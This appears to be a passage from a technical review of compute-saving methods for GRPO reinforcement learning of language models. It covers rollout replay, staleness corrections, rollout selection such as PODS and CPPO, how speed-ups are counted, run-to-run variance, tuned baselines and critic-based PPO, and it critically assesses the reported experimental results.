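An Atari agent can recompute a stored move's error with one pass through its network, but a GRPO advantage depends on the rest of the group. Refreshing it would require sampling a new group, which storing the rollout was meant to avoid. If the model's success rate on the prompt rises from one in eight to one half, a fresh success has an advantage of 1, but the stored one keeps its old advantage of 2.65, so training continues to reinforce that solution as if success were still rare.

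The stored token probabilities also become outdated as the model changes. GRPO's clipped ratio partly corrects for this, but only token by token. The exact correction for a whole response is the product of all its token ratios. Even if each of 1,000 tokens has become only 0.1% more likely, that product is about 2.7.

The ratio can also be wrong from the start, because sampling and training software may compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* describes how the two problems become hard to separate when a system hasn't kept the training program's old probabilities. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that once the two programs agree exactly, unclipped importance weights keep training stable on rollouts from 64 model versions earlier. Those rollouts were old because sampling and updating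 overlapped, so the same limit may not hold when a system replays old rollouts for their large advantages.

Yoo and colleagues limit staleness rather than fully correcting for it. They delete rollouts more than ten training steps old, and each update uses all the new rollouts from mixed groups plus half as many old ones. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gradually lowers a rollout's priority as it ages.

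Raising the age limit on replayed rollouts from ten steps to 60 lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 16.6% to 15.3%, while GRPO scored 15.8%. Even at 60 steps, clipping affected fewer than 1% of the replayed tokens, so a low clipping rate does not guarantee that old data are harmless. On the 4B model, accuracy fell to 23.5%, below GRPO's 26.7%, when new rollouts had to compete with old ones for places in the update. Each of these ablations used one training run.

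#### What replay gains

The main comparison used three runs per method. The last two columns give the share of problems solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, replay | Solved at least once, GRPO | Solved at least once, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 11.8 | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.9 | 16.5 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
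| Qwen3-4B | 27.8 | 29.4 | 42.0 | 48.9 |

The 4B model had the largest gain in accuracy, but that gain is also the least certain. It is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.4 points, whereas the smaller models' gains are more than three times their standard errors. The 4B model's gain in problems solved at least once is more convincing. A single run on an 8B model, with smaller batches, gained only 0.1 points in accuracy. Before training, that model already solved more of the prompts at least half the time, so rare successes made up less of the available signal.

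On the 1.7B model, replaying rollouts at random gave 16.2% accuracy, so much of the gain may come from reuse itself. Prioritizing rollouts made a larger difference to the share of problems solved at least once, which was 32.4%, against 29.0% with random replay. These figures also come from single runs.

Replay made each training step on the 4B model 24% longer, with the update taking 93 seconds instead of 40. On four competition benchmarks, replay reached GRPO's final accuracy after 151 steps instead of 200, which required a quarter fewer new rollouts but only about 6% less time. The time saving would be larger in a system where sampling takes up most of the step time.

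### What each method saves and shifts

| Method | Sampling | Updating | How the data differ from the current model's ordinary rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARRoL | Less per step | About half per step | Survival depends on how a rollout looked at 512 tokens |
| Prefix sampling | Fewer steps, and less text per step for agents | Fewer steps, but more mixed groups in each | Some rollouts start from openings that the program chose |
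| Rollout-level replay | Fewer new rollouts for the same accuracy | More per step | Some rollouts and advantages are up to ten steps old, and large advantages are more common |

Of the three, only ARRoL reduces the compute used in both phases of a step. The other two save compute mainly by reducing the number of steps the model needs, so their savings are harder to predict for a new task.

ARRoL's shift is also the easiest to correct. Each rollout's survival probability is known, so ARRoL could use it for importance weighting, though this would add noise. Replay can correct only approximately for changed token probabilities, and it needs new samples to update its old advantages. Prefix sampling doesn't train the model on how to begin a response, and reweighting the continuations can't fix this. That training has to come from rollouts that start at the prompt.

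## What the speed and accuracy measurements show

Reported speed-ups from selecting rollouts after sampling range from about 1.2x to more than 8x. They come from different models, hardware and baselines, and "faster" doesn't always mean the same thing.

### Four ways to count

A trainer can measure a method's savings in prompts, rollouts sampled, rollouts used for updates, or hours. Suppose GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt reaches a target accuracy after 1,000 steps, and a method that samples 64 and keeps 16 reaches it after 600. Suppose also that each step uses one prompt, sampling 16 rollouts takes 4 seconds, and updating on 16 takes 6 seconds.

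| | GRPO | 64 sampled, 16 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 600 |
| Rollouts sampled | 16,000 | 38,400 |
| Rollouts used in updates | 16,000 | 9,600 |
| Hours, if sampling 64 takes 6 seconds | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Hours, if sampling 64 takes 16 seconds | 2.8 | 3.7 |

The method uses fewer prompts and updates but 2.4 times as many rollouts. Whether it saves time depends on how much spare capacity the GPU has. A GPU with spare capacity can sample 64 rollouts in little more time than 16, while a fully loaded one takes four times as long. Trainers pay for GPU hours, but results measured in hours carry over to other systems less well than results measured in rollouts.

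The ranking of two methods can depend on whether they are compared at equal updates, training time or generated tokens. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that scores each part of a solution by sampling continuations from it. After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.5 points higher with this reward than with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. The model scored 7.8 points lower than with GRPO at equal training time, and 14.3 points lower at equal numbers of generated tokens.

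### How much time a smaller update can save

If updates take a share $u$ of each step and the program keeps a quarter of the rollouts, a step takes $1-\tfrac34u$ of its former time. The whole speed-up is then

$$\frac{\text{steps without selection}}{\text{steps with selection}} \times \frac{1}{1-\tfrac34u}.$$

If the number of steps stays the same, halving the training time requires $\tfrac34u \ge \tfrac12$, where $u$ is the share of the original time spent on updates. That share must therefore be at least two thirds, and few measured systems come close to it.

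In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) timed a 1.5-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and found that sampling took 320 seconds per step and the update took 36. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, responses were at most 380 tokens long and updates took 61% of the time. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, sampling took 65% to 72% of a step before the speed-up, which leaves at most 35% for updates. In the tool-calling experiments by Liu and colleagues, updates took three to five times as much computation as sampling.

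| Training task | Updates' share of the time | Speed-up from keeping a quarter of the rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 75–83% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Mathematics, up to 380 tokens | 61% | 1.8 |
| Reasoning, before speculative decoding | at most 28–35% | at most 1.3–1.4 |
| Mathematics, up to 8,192 tokens | 10% | 1.08 |

In the last case, even removing the update would make a step only 1.11 times as fast. Papers on selection seldom report the time per step and the number of steps separately, although a reader needs both to predict the results on another system.

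Some headline speed figures count only training steps. For example, Zhu, Jiang and their co-workers propose a method that selects prompts, and training on the full dataset took 2.66 times as many steps as their method. That figure leaves out the rollouts that the method samples for every prompt before training starts.

### The PODS speed-ups

Xu and colleagues measured how long PODS and GRPO took to reach 99% of GRPO's peak test accuracy in six settings, using models with three to seven billion parameters. The four single-GPU settings used LoRA, and the other two trained all the weights.

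| Test and model | GPUs | PODS: sampled, used | GRPO: sampled, used | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 3B | 1 | 64, 16 | 16, 16 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 64, 16 | 8, 8 | 3.0 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 3B | 1 | 32, 8 | 16, 16 | 2.0 |
| Chemistry, Qwen2.5 3B | 1 | 64, 16 | 16, 16 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 3B | 8 | 512, 128 | 512, 512 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 512, 128 | 512, 512 | 1.7 |

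PODS was ahead in all six settings. In the first two, Xu and colleagues also tested the models on MATH and on GSM8K Platinum, a version of GSM8K meant to resist contamination, and PODS was ahead there too. So the gains don't depend on one test set or one model family.

The speed-ups are less precise than they look, because accuracy rises slowly near its peak and a small error in accuracy becomes a large error in time. If GRPO gains one point over its last two hours, misjudging its accuracy by half a point shifts its estimated finishing time by an hour. Xu and colleagues plot error bands around the accuracy curves but give no intervals for the speed-ups.

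#### The single-GPU baselines

On a single GPU, PODS sampled two to eight times as many rollouts per prompt as GRPO. This comparison is fair if memory limits the update and sampling takes little compute, because the time measured for PODS includes the extra sampling. But it doesn't separate the effect of the larger pool from the effect of the selection rule.

The listed update sizes for the two methods match in only two of the four settings, although according to the text they were the same in all of them. In the setting with the 3.0-fold speed-up, PODS updated on 16 rollouts per prompt and GRPO on 8. GRPO's small groups were also more likely to have zero reward variance, which makes them useless for training. At a success rate of 90%, this happens in 43% of groups of eight, compared with about 0.1% of pools of 64. A GRPO run with larger groups and gradient accumulation would have been a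 stronger baseline, and the speed-up over it would probably have been smaller.

On MATH the mismatch was reversed, with PODS training on 8 rollouts and GRPO on 16. PODS was still twice as fast while sampling only twice as many rollouts as GRPO, which makes this the most convincing single-GPU result.

#### The multi-GPU baselines

With eight GPUs, both methods sampled 512 rollouts per prompt, so a larger pool can't explain the difference. But PODS updated on only a quarter of the rollouts. That alone would make training 1.7 times as fast if updates took 55% of GRPO's time and the model learned equally well from each step. Training on a random 128 of the 512 rollouts might have worked just as well. Xu and colleagues compared max-variance selection with random selection only in the first single-GPU setting, where max-variance selection did better.

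The software may also have slowed the baseline's sampling. The training library that Xu and colleagues extended ties sampling to gradient accumulation, so GRPO generated its 512 rollouts in 16 rounds of 32, while PODS used four rounds of 128. In their timing tests, larger rounds took less time per token. The baseline could also sample in rounds of 128 and split only the update into smaller pieces. The multi-GPU results therefore show that training on 128 selected rollouts beat this implementation of training on all 512, but they provide little evidence about the selection rule.

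### Retests of CPPO

CPPO's developers reported that it was up to 8 times as fast as GRPO on GSM8K and 3.5 times as fast on MATH, without a loss of accuracy. Other groups have measured smaller speedups. In the FastRL experiments, CPPO was 1.47 times as fast as GRPO on average with models that accept images, and 1.85 times as fast with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. The DPPO experiments found the smallest speedups, 1.35 and 1.32 times.

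Those experiments trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on MATH and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The table gives the published averages and the averages of the four benchmarks other than AIME.

| Method | 4B: speed-up | 4B: all six | 4B: without AIME | 8B: speed-up | 8B: all six | 8B: without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 33.44 | 46.53 | 1 | 33.55 | 46.37 |
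| CPPO | 1.35 | 31.58 | 44.25 | 1.32 | 31.71 | 44.43 |
| GRESO | 2.31 | 35.10 | 47.78 | 1.88 | 35.45 | 47.77 |
| DPPO | 2.37 | 36.80 | 48.22 | 1.90 | 36.87 | 47.72 |

CPPO scored below GRPO on every benchmark with both models. This is weak evidence that CPPO's original results may not carry over. Groups had only five rollouts here, compared with 16 in CPPO's own experiments, so CPPO had fewer to choose from. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. The six benchmarks all test the same trained model, so one unlucky run could lower all six scores.

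The AIME results need more caution. DPPO's largest gain was on AIME 2024, where it scored 17.5% and GRPO scored 7.5%. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, the ten-point gain is 12 more correct answers out of 120. The experiments also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which is too short for many competition problems. Qwen3-8B scored 8.3% on AIME 2025 with GRPO here, but 67.9% in the baseline for prefix sampling. The DPPO scores therefore mostly reflect how well a model solves problems in short responses.

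The AIME scores also appear to contain an error. They are identical for the 4B and 8B models under all four methods and in both years, which would almost never happen by chance. The 4B model's scores are probably the wrong ones, because only one of its four averages matches the six underlying scores, compared with three of four for the 8B model.

Without AIME, DPPO's lead over GRPO falls from more than three points to 1.7 on the 4B model and 1.4 on the 8B model, while CPPO is still about two points behind GRPO. GRESO is then within half a point of DPPO on the 4B model and level with it on the 8B model, at almost the same speed. GRESO only skips prompts, so selecting among finished rollouts seems to have contributed little here.

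### When updates take most of the time

In tool calling, keeping a quarter of the rollouts could in theory make training up to 2.7 times as fast with the same number of steps. This makes the 2.6-fold speed-up that Liu and colleagues report on multi-turn tasks plausible, although an unknown part of it comes from skipping solved prompts.

The study by Liu and colleagues also shows how easily evaluation results can mislead. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark for calling functions, Qwen3-4B scored 22.7% with the default system prompt. Adding a few instructions to the prompt raised the score to 37.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.4%, a much smaller gain. Scores also varied by up to about 3 points with the random seed, and by 6 to 8 points with how the program formatted earlier turns.

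These effects matter for the speed-up because Liu and colleagues measured it as the time to reach comparable performance. If training raises the score by about two points in total, noise of one or two points can greatly change when a run appears to reach that level. The model's score rose more on a second benchmark, ACEBench, from 65.4% to 77.5%, which shows that the training worked. That test had no ordinary GRPO run for comparison, so it doesn't show how much selection contributed.

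### Long responses and larger models

*QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest test with long responses. It samples 16 rollouts per prompt and keeps 8, selecting by length. The selection roughly preserves the proportion of right and wrong answers but favours short right answers and long wrong ones, which teaches the model to be brief. The comparison includes GRPO with 8 rollouts and GRPO with all 16. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, response length in tokens, and training time relative to GRPO with 8.

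| Model | Sampled, used | Accuracy | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 8, 8 | 58.4 | 12,419 | 1.00 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16, 16 | 58.2 | 14,734 | 2.13 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16, 8 (QLPO) | 58.4 | 8,090 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8, 8 | 43.0 | 2,095 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16, 16 | 43.3 | 2,315 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16, 8 (QLPO) | 43.4 | 1,071 | 1.13 |

Updating on 8 of 16 rollouts gave the same accuracy as updating on all 16, in about half the time on the smaller model and two thirds of the time on the larger one. This does not strongly support discarding rollouts, because ordinary GRPO with only 8 rollouts was just as accurate and slightly faster. The extra rollouts made responses shorter but had no measurable effect on accuracy.

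The times also combine two effects. QLPO has a smaller update than GRPO with 16 rollouts. Its responses also become much shorter during training, which saves time in both phases. A max-variance rule would save time only through the smaller update. But it might improve accuracy by changing the balance of right and wrong answers, which QLPO deliberately preserves, so these experiments don't rule out a benefit from PODS on long responses.

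Chen and colleagues also trained two larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, QLPO averaged 62.6% and GRPO 62.2%. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, QLPO averaged 85.0% and GRPO 85.4%. Depending on the model, total training time ranged from 8.4% shorter to 16.3% longer than with GRPO. Selection by length is therefore practical at this scale, but its benefit lies more in reducing the compute needed to run the trained model than in speeding up training.

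The DPPO experiments also included Qwen3-32B, again with the limit of 1,024 tokens. Heavy pruning of both prompts and rollouts made training 2.57 times as fast and raised accuracy on MATH from 80.4% to 83.7%. Pruning half of the candidate rollouts but no prompts made training 1.23 times as fast and raised accuracy to 82.0%. The smaller speed-up is the relevant one for rollout selection, though pruning more rollouts could have sped up training more.

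### How much two runs can differ

Most of the accuracy gains in these experiments are between half a point and three points, and they often come from a single run of each method. Studies with repeated runs suggest how often gains of that size could occur by chance.

*Selective Rollout* compares ordinary GRPO with early stopping, which stops a whole group when its partial rollouts look too similar. Each version had four runs on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. Early stopping cut training time by 10.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the time saving is clear. Success on held-out tasks varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points for ordinary GRPO and 7.1 with early stopping.

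Part of this variation must come from the test, which had only 50 tasks. The GRPO runs ended with a success rate of 41.5%, and at that rate a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of 7 points even if every run produces an equally good model. A difference of two or three points between single runs would therefore be almost no evidence that one run produced a better model.

Singh and colleagues provide a more precise estimate, based on 1,668 runs on six small models. They gave competing methods the same random seeds and chose their main comparisons in advance. In an experiment on prompt selection, the program drew 24 prompts at each step and used the model's hidden state to predict its success rate on each one. It then trained the model on the six prompts with predicted rates nearest 50% and two others chosen at random.

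With the same number of generated tokens, Qwen3-0.6B ended 1.7 points more accurate than with ordinary GRPO, and Qwen2.5-1.5B ended 0.8 points more accurate. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The other four models had no significant gain on the same training set. Choosing 8 of the 24 prompts at random didn't help, so the two models' gains came from how the prompts were chosen.

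The gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B is an average over 60 pairs of runs, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.1 points. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the difference within a single pair, so one pair could easily have shown a loss of 1.5 points or a gain of 3. Many of the single-run comparisons between selection rules are no more informative than one such pair, especially as they lack matching seeds.

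Larger models don't necessarily make the differences clearer. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared eight methods for selecting or reweighting training data with uniform sampling on Qwen2.5-7B. Uniform GRPO raised overall accuracy by 7.8 points, and none of the eight methods differed from it by more than the statistical uncertainty. Their averages spanned only about one point. No method was clearly best on Llama 3.1 8B either. These results suggest that any reliable gain at this scale is small, though they don't prove that the methods are equivalent, and longer training or other settings could still separate them.

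### A better-tuned baseline

A selection method can also look good because the ordinary run's learning rate is too low. When Singh and colleagues doubled GRPO's learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, matching prompt selection at the original rate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the rate doubled throughout training lowered accuracy, but doubling it at the start and reducing it to zero brought GRPO within half a point of prompt selection.

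Prompt selection mostly helped the models reach the same accuracy sooner. On both models, it reached GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens and about 86% of the time. On Qwen3-0.6B, it led by 1.9 points at the planned budget, but by 0.5 points when both methods trained for twice as long.

The same objection could apply to PODS. Xu and colleagues list a single learning rate for both PODS and GRPO in each setting. Selection changes the size of each prompt's gradient, so the best rate for one method may not suit the other. A longer run or a learning rate tuned for GRPO might close part of the gap.

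Singh and colleagues also found that the number of useful groups, those with both right and wrong answers, was a poor guide to accuracy. Prompt selection raised the share of such groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting with the usual learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of these settings, and not in those where the share had risen most. Prompt difficulty was a better predictor. Selection helped when the model was likely to fail on the average candidate prompt, because choosing prompts with a success rate near 50% then moved training towards easier ones. The researchers used this rule to make six predictions in advance, and five were correct, though four of those were predictions of no gain.

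Leverage is a signal-to-noise calculation for a single update, so a method that keeps 90% of the effective samples while updating on a quarter of the rollouts won't necessarily learn almost four times as much per update rollout over a whole run. In a related experiment, Singh and colleagues calculated the efficiency of different gradients, taking noise into account. One method's gradient was 1.36 times as efficient per generated token as GRPO's. Extrapolating from this gave an average lead of 2.0 points, but the actual lead was 0.2.

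### More prompts instead of more rollouts

A fair test should compare selection with other uses of the same compute, such as more prompts per step with fewer rollouts each, which Xu and colleagues themselves suggest.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studied how to divide a fixed batch between prompts and rollouts per prompt. With 8,192 rollouts per batch and an easy set of problems, the best number of rollouts per prompt was low for small training budgets and rose along an S-shaped curve as the budget grew. More rollouts per prompt gave a better signal on each problem but left room for fewer problems in the batch. On a hard set, the pattern was less regular, and the best division depended strongly on the stage of training.

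If this carries over to smaller batches, short training runs on easy problems should favour more prompts. Most PODS experiments fit that description, since five of the six settings used GSM8K or other short-answer problems at a small scale. A baseline with more prompts might have done particularly well there. The playbook's experiments train on every rollout, so they can't show whether max-variance selection would change the best division.

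Dynamic sampling also uses extra rollouts. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, it ended 1.8 points below GRPO when both methods had generated the same number of tokens, including those in the extra rollouts. Liu and colleagues found that it increased training time substantially.

### A learned critic

Another alternative is to use a value model, or critic, which GRPO dropped. It reduces gradient noise without requiring a large group of responses for each prompt, but training it takes time and its errors can bias the update.

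Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic or Not to Critic*, compared GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 runs at Scale AI. They varied the number of rollouts per update and how PPO estimated advantages, from relying heavily on its critic's predictions to relying mostly on the final reward.

PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. In mathematics, with Qwen2.5-3B and responses of up to 4,096 tokens, GRPO at 1,024 rollouts per update did better than the version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic and matched the versions that relied on the critic less. With Qwen3.5-4B working in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO did better at 128 rollouts, and GRPO matched it by 2,048. The mathematics results are averages of three runs, but the terminal results come from one run per setting.

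Wei and colleagues attribute the pattern to the critic, which reduces noise but adds bias through its errors. A larger batch also reduces noise, so the critic helps less, but the bias doesn't shrink. Longer tasks have noisier gradients, so GRPO needs a larger batch to catch up. In Pendulum, a simple control problem, GRPO overtook a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic at a batch size of 4 when an attempt had 5 actions, but only at 65,536 when an attempt had 200.

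Wei and colleagues found that when compute was limited, PPO's critic could save enough rollouts to make up for the compute used to train it, but that at large budgets GRPO could match PPO with less training compute. Singh and colleagues tested a critic that needs much less compute, a linear regression on the model's hidden states, and used its predictions as baselines at several points in each response. With equal numbers of generated tokens, this method scored 0.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO. But fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and with equal training time the method scored 0.7 points lower.

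This makes PPO a natural alternative to PODS and CPPO, which are most attractive when memory limits an update to a few rollouts. A critic is also most useful when updates are small, but a full-size critic takes up memory, leaving room for even fewer rollouts. The PODS and CPPO experiments used only GRPO as the baseline, so it is unclear whether someone with little memory should use that memory for a critic or use more sampling time to generate a larger pool of rollouts.
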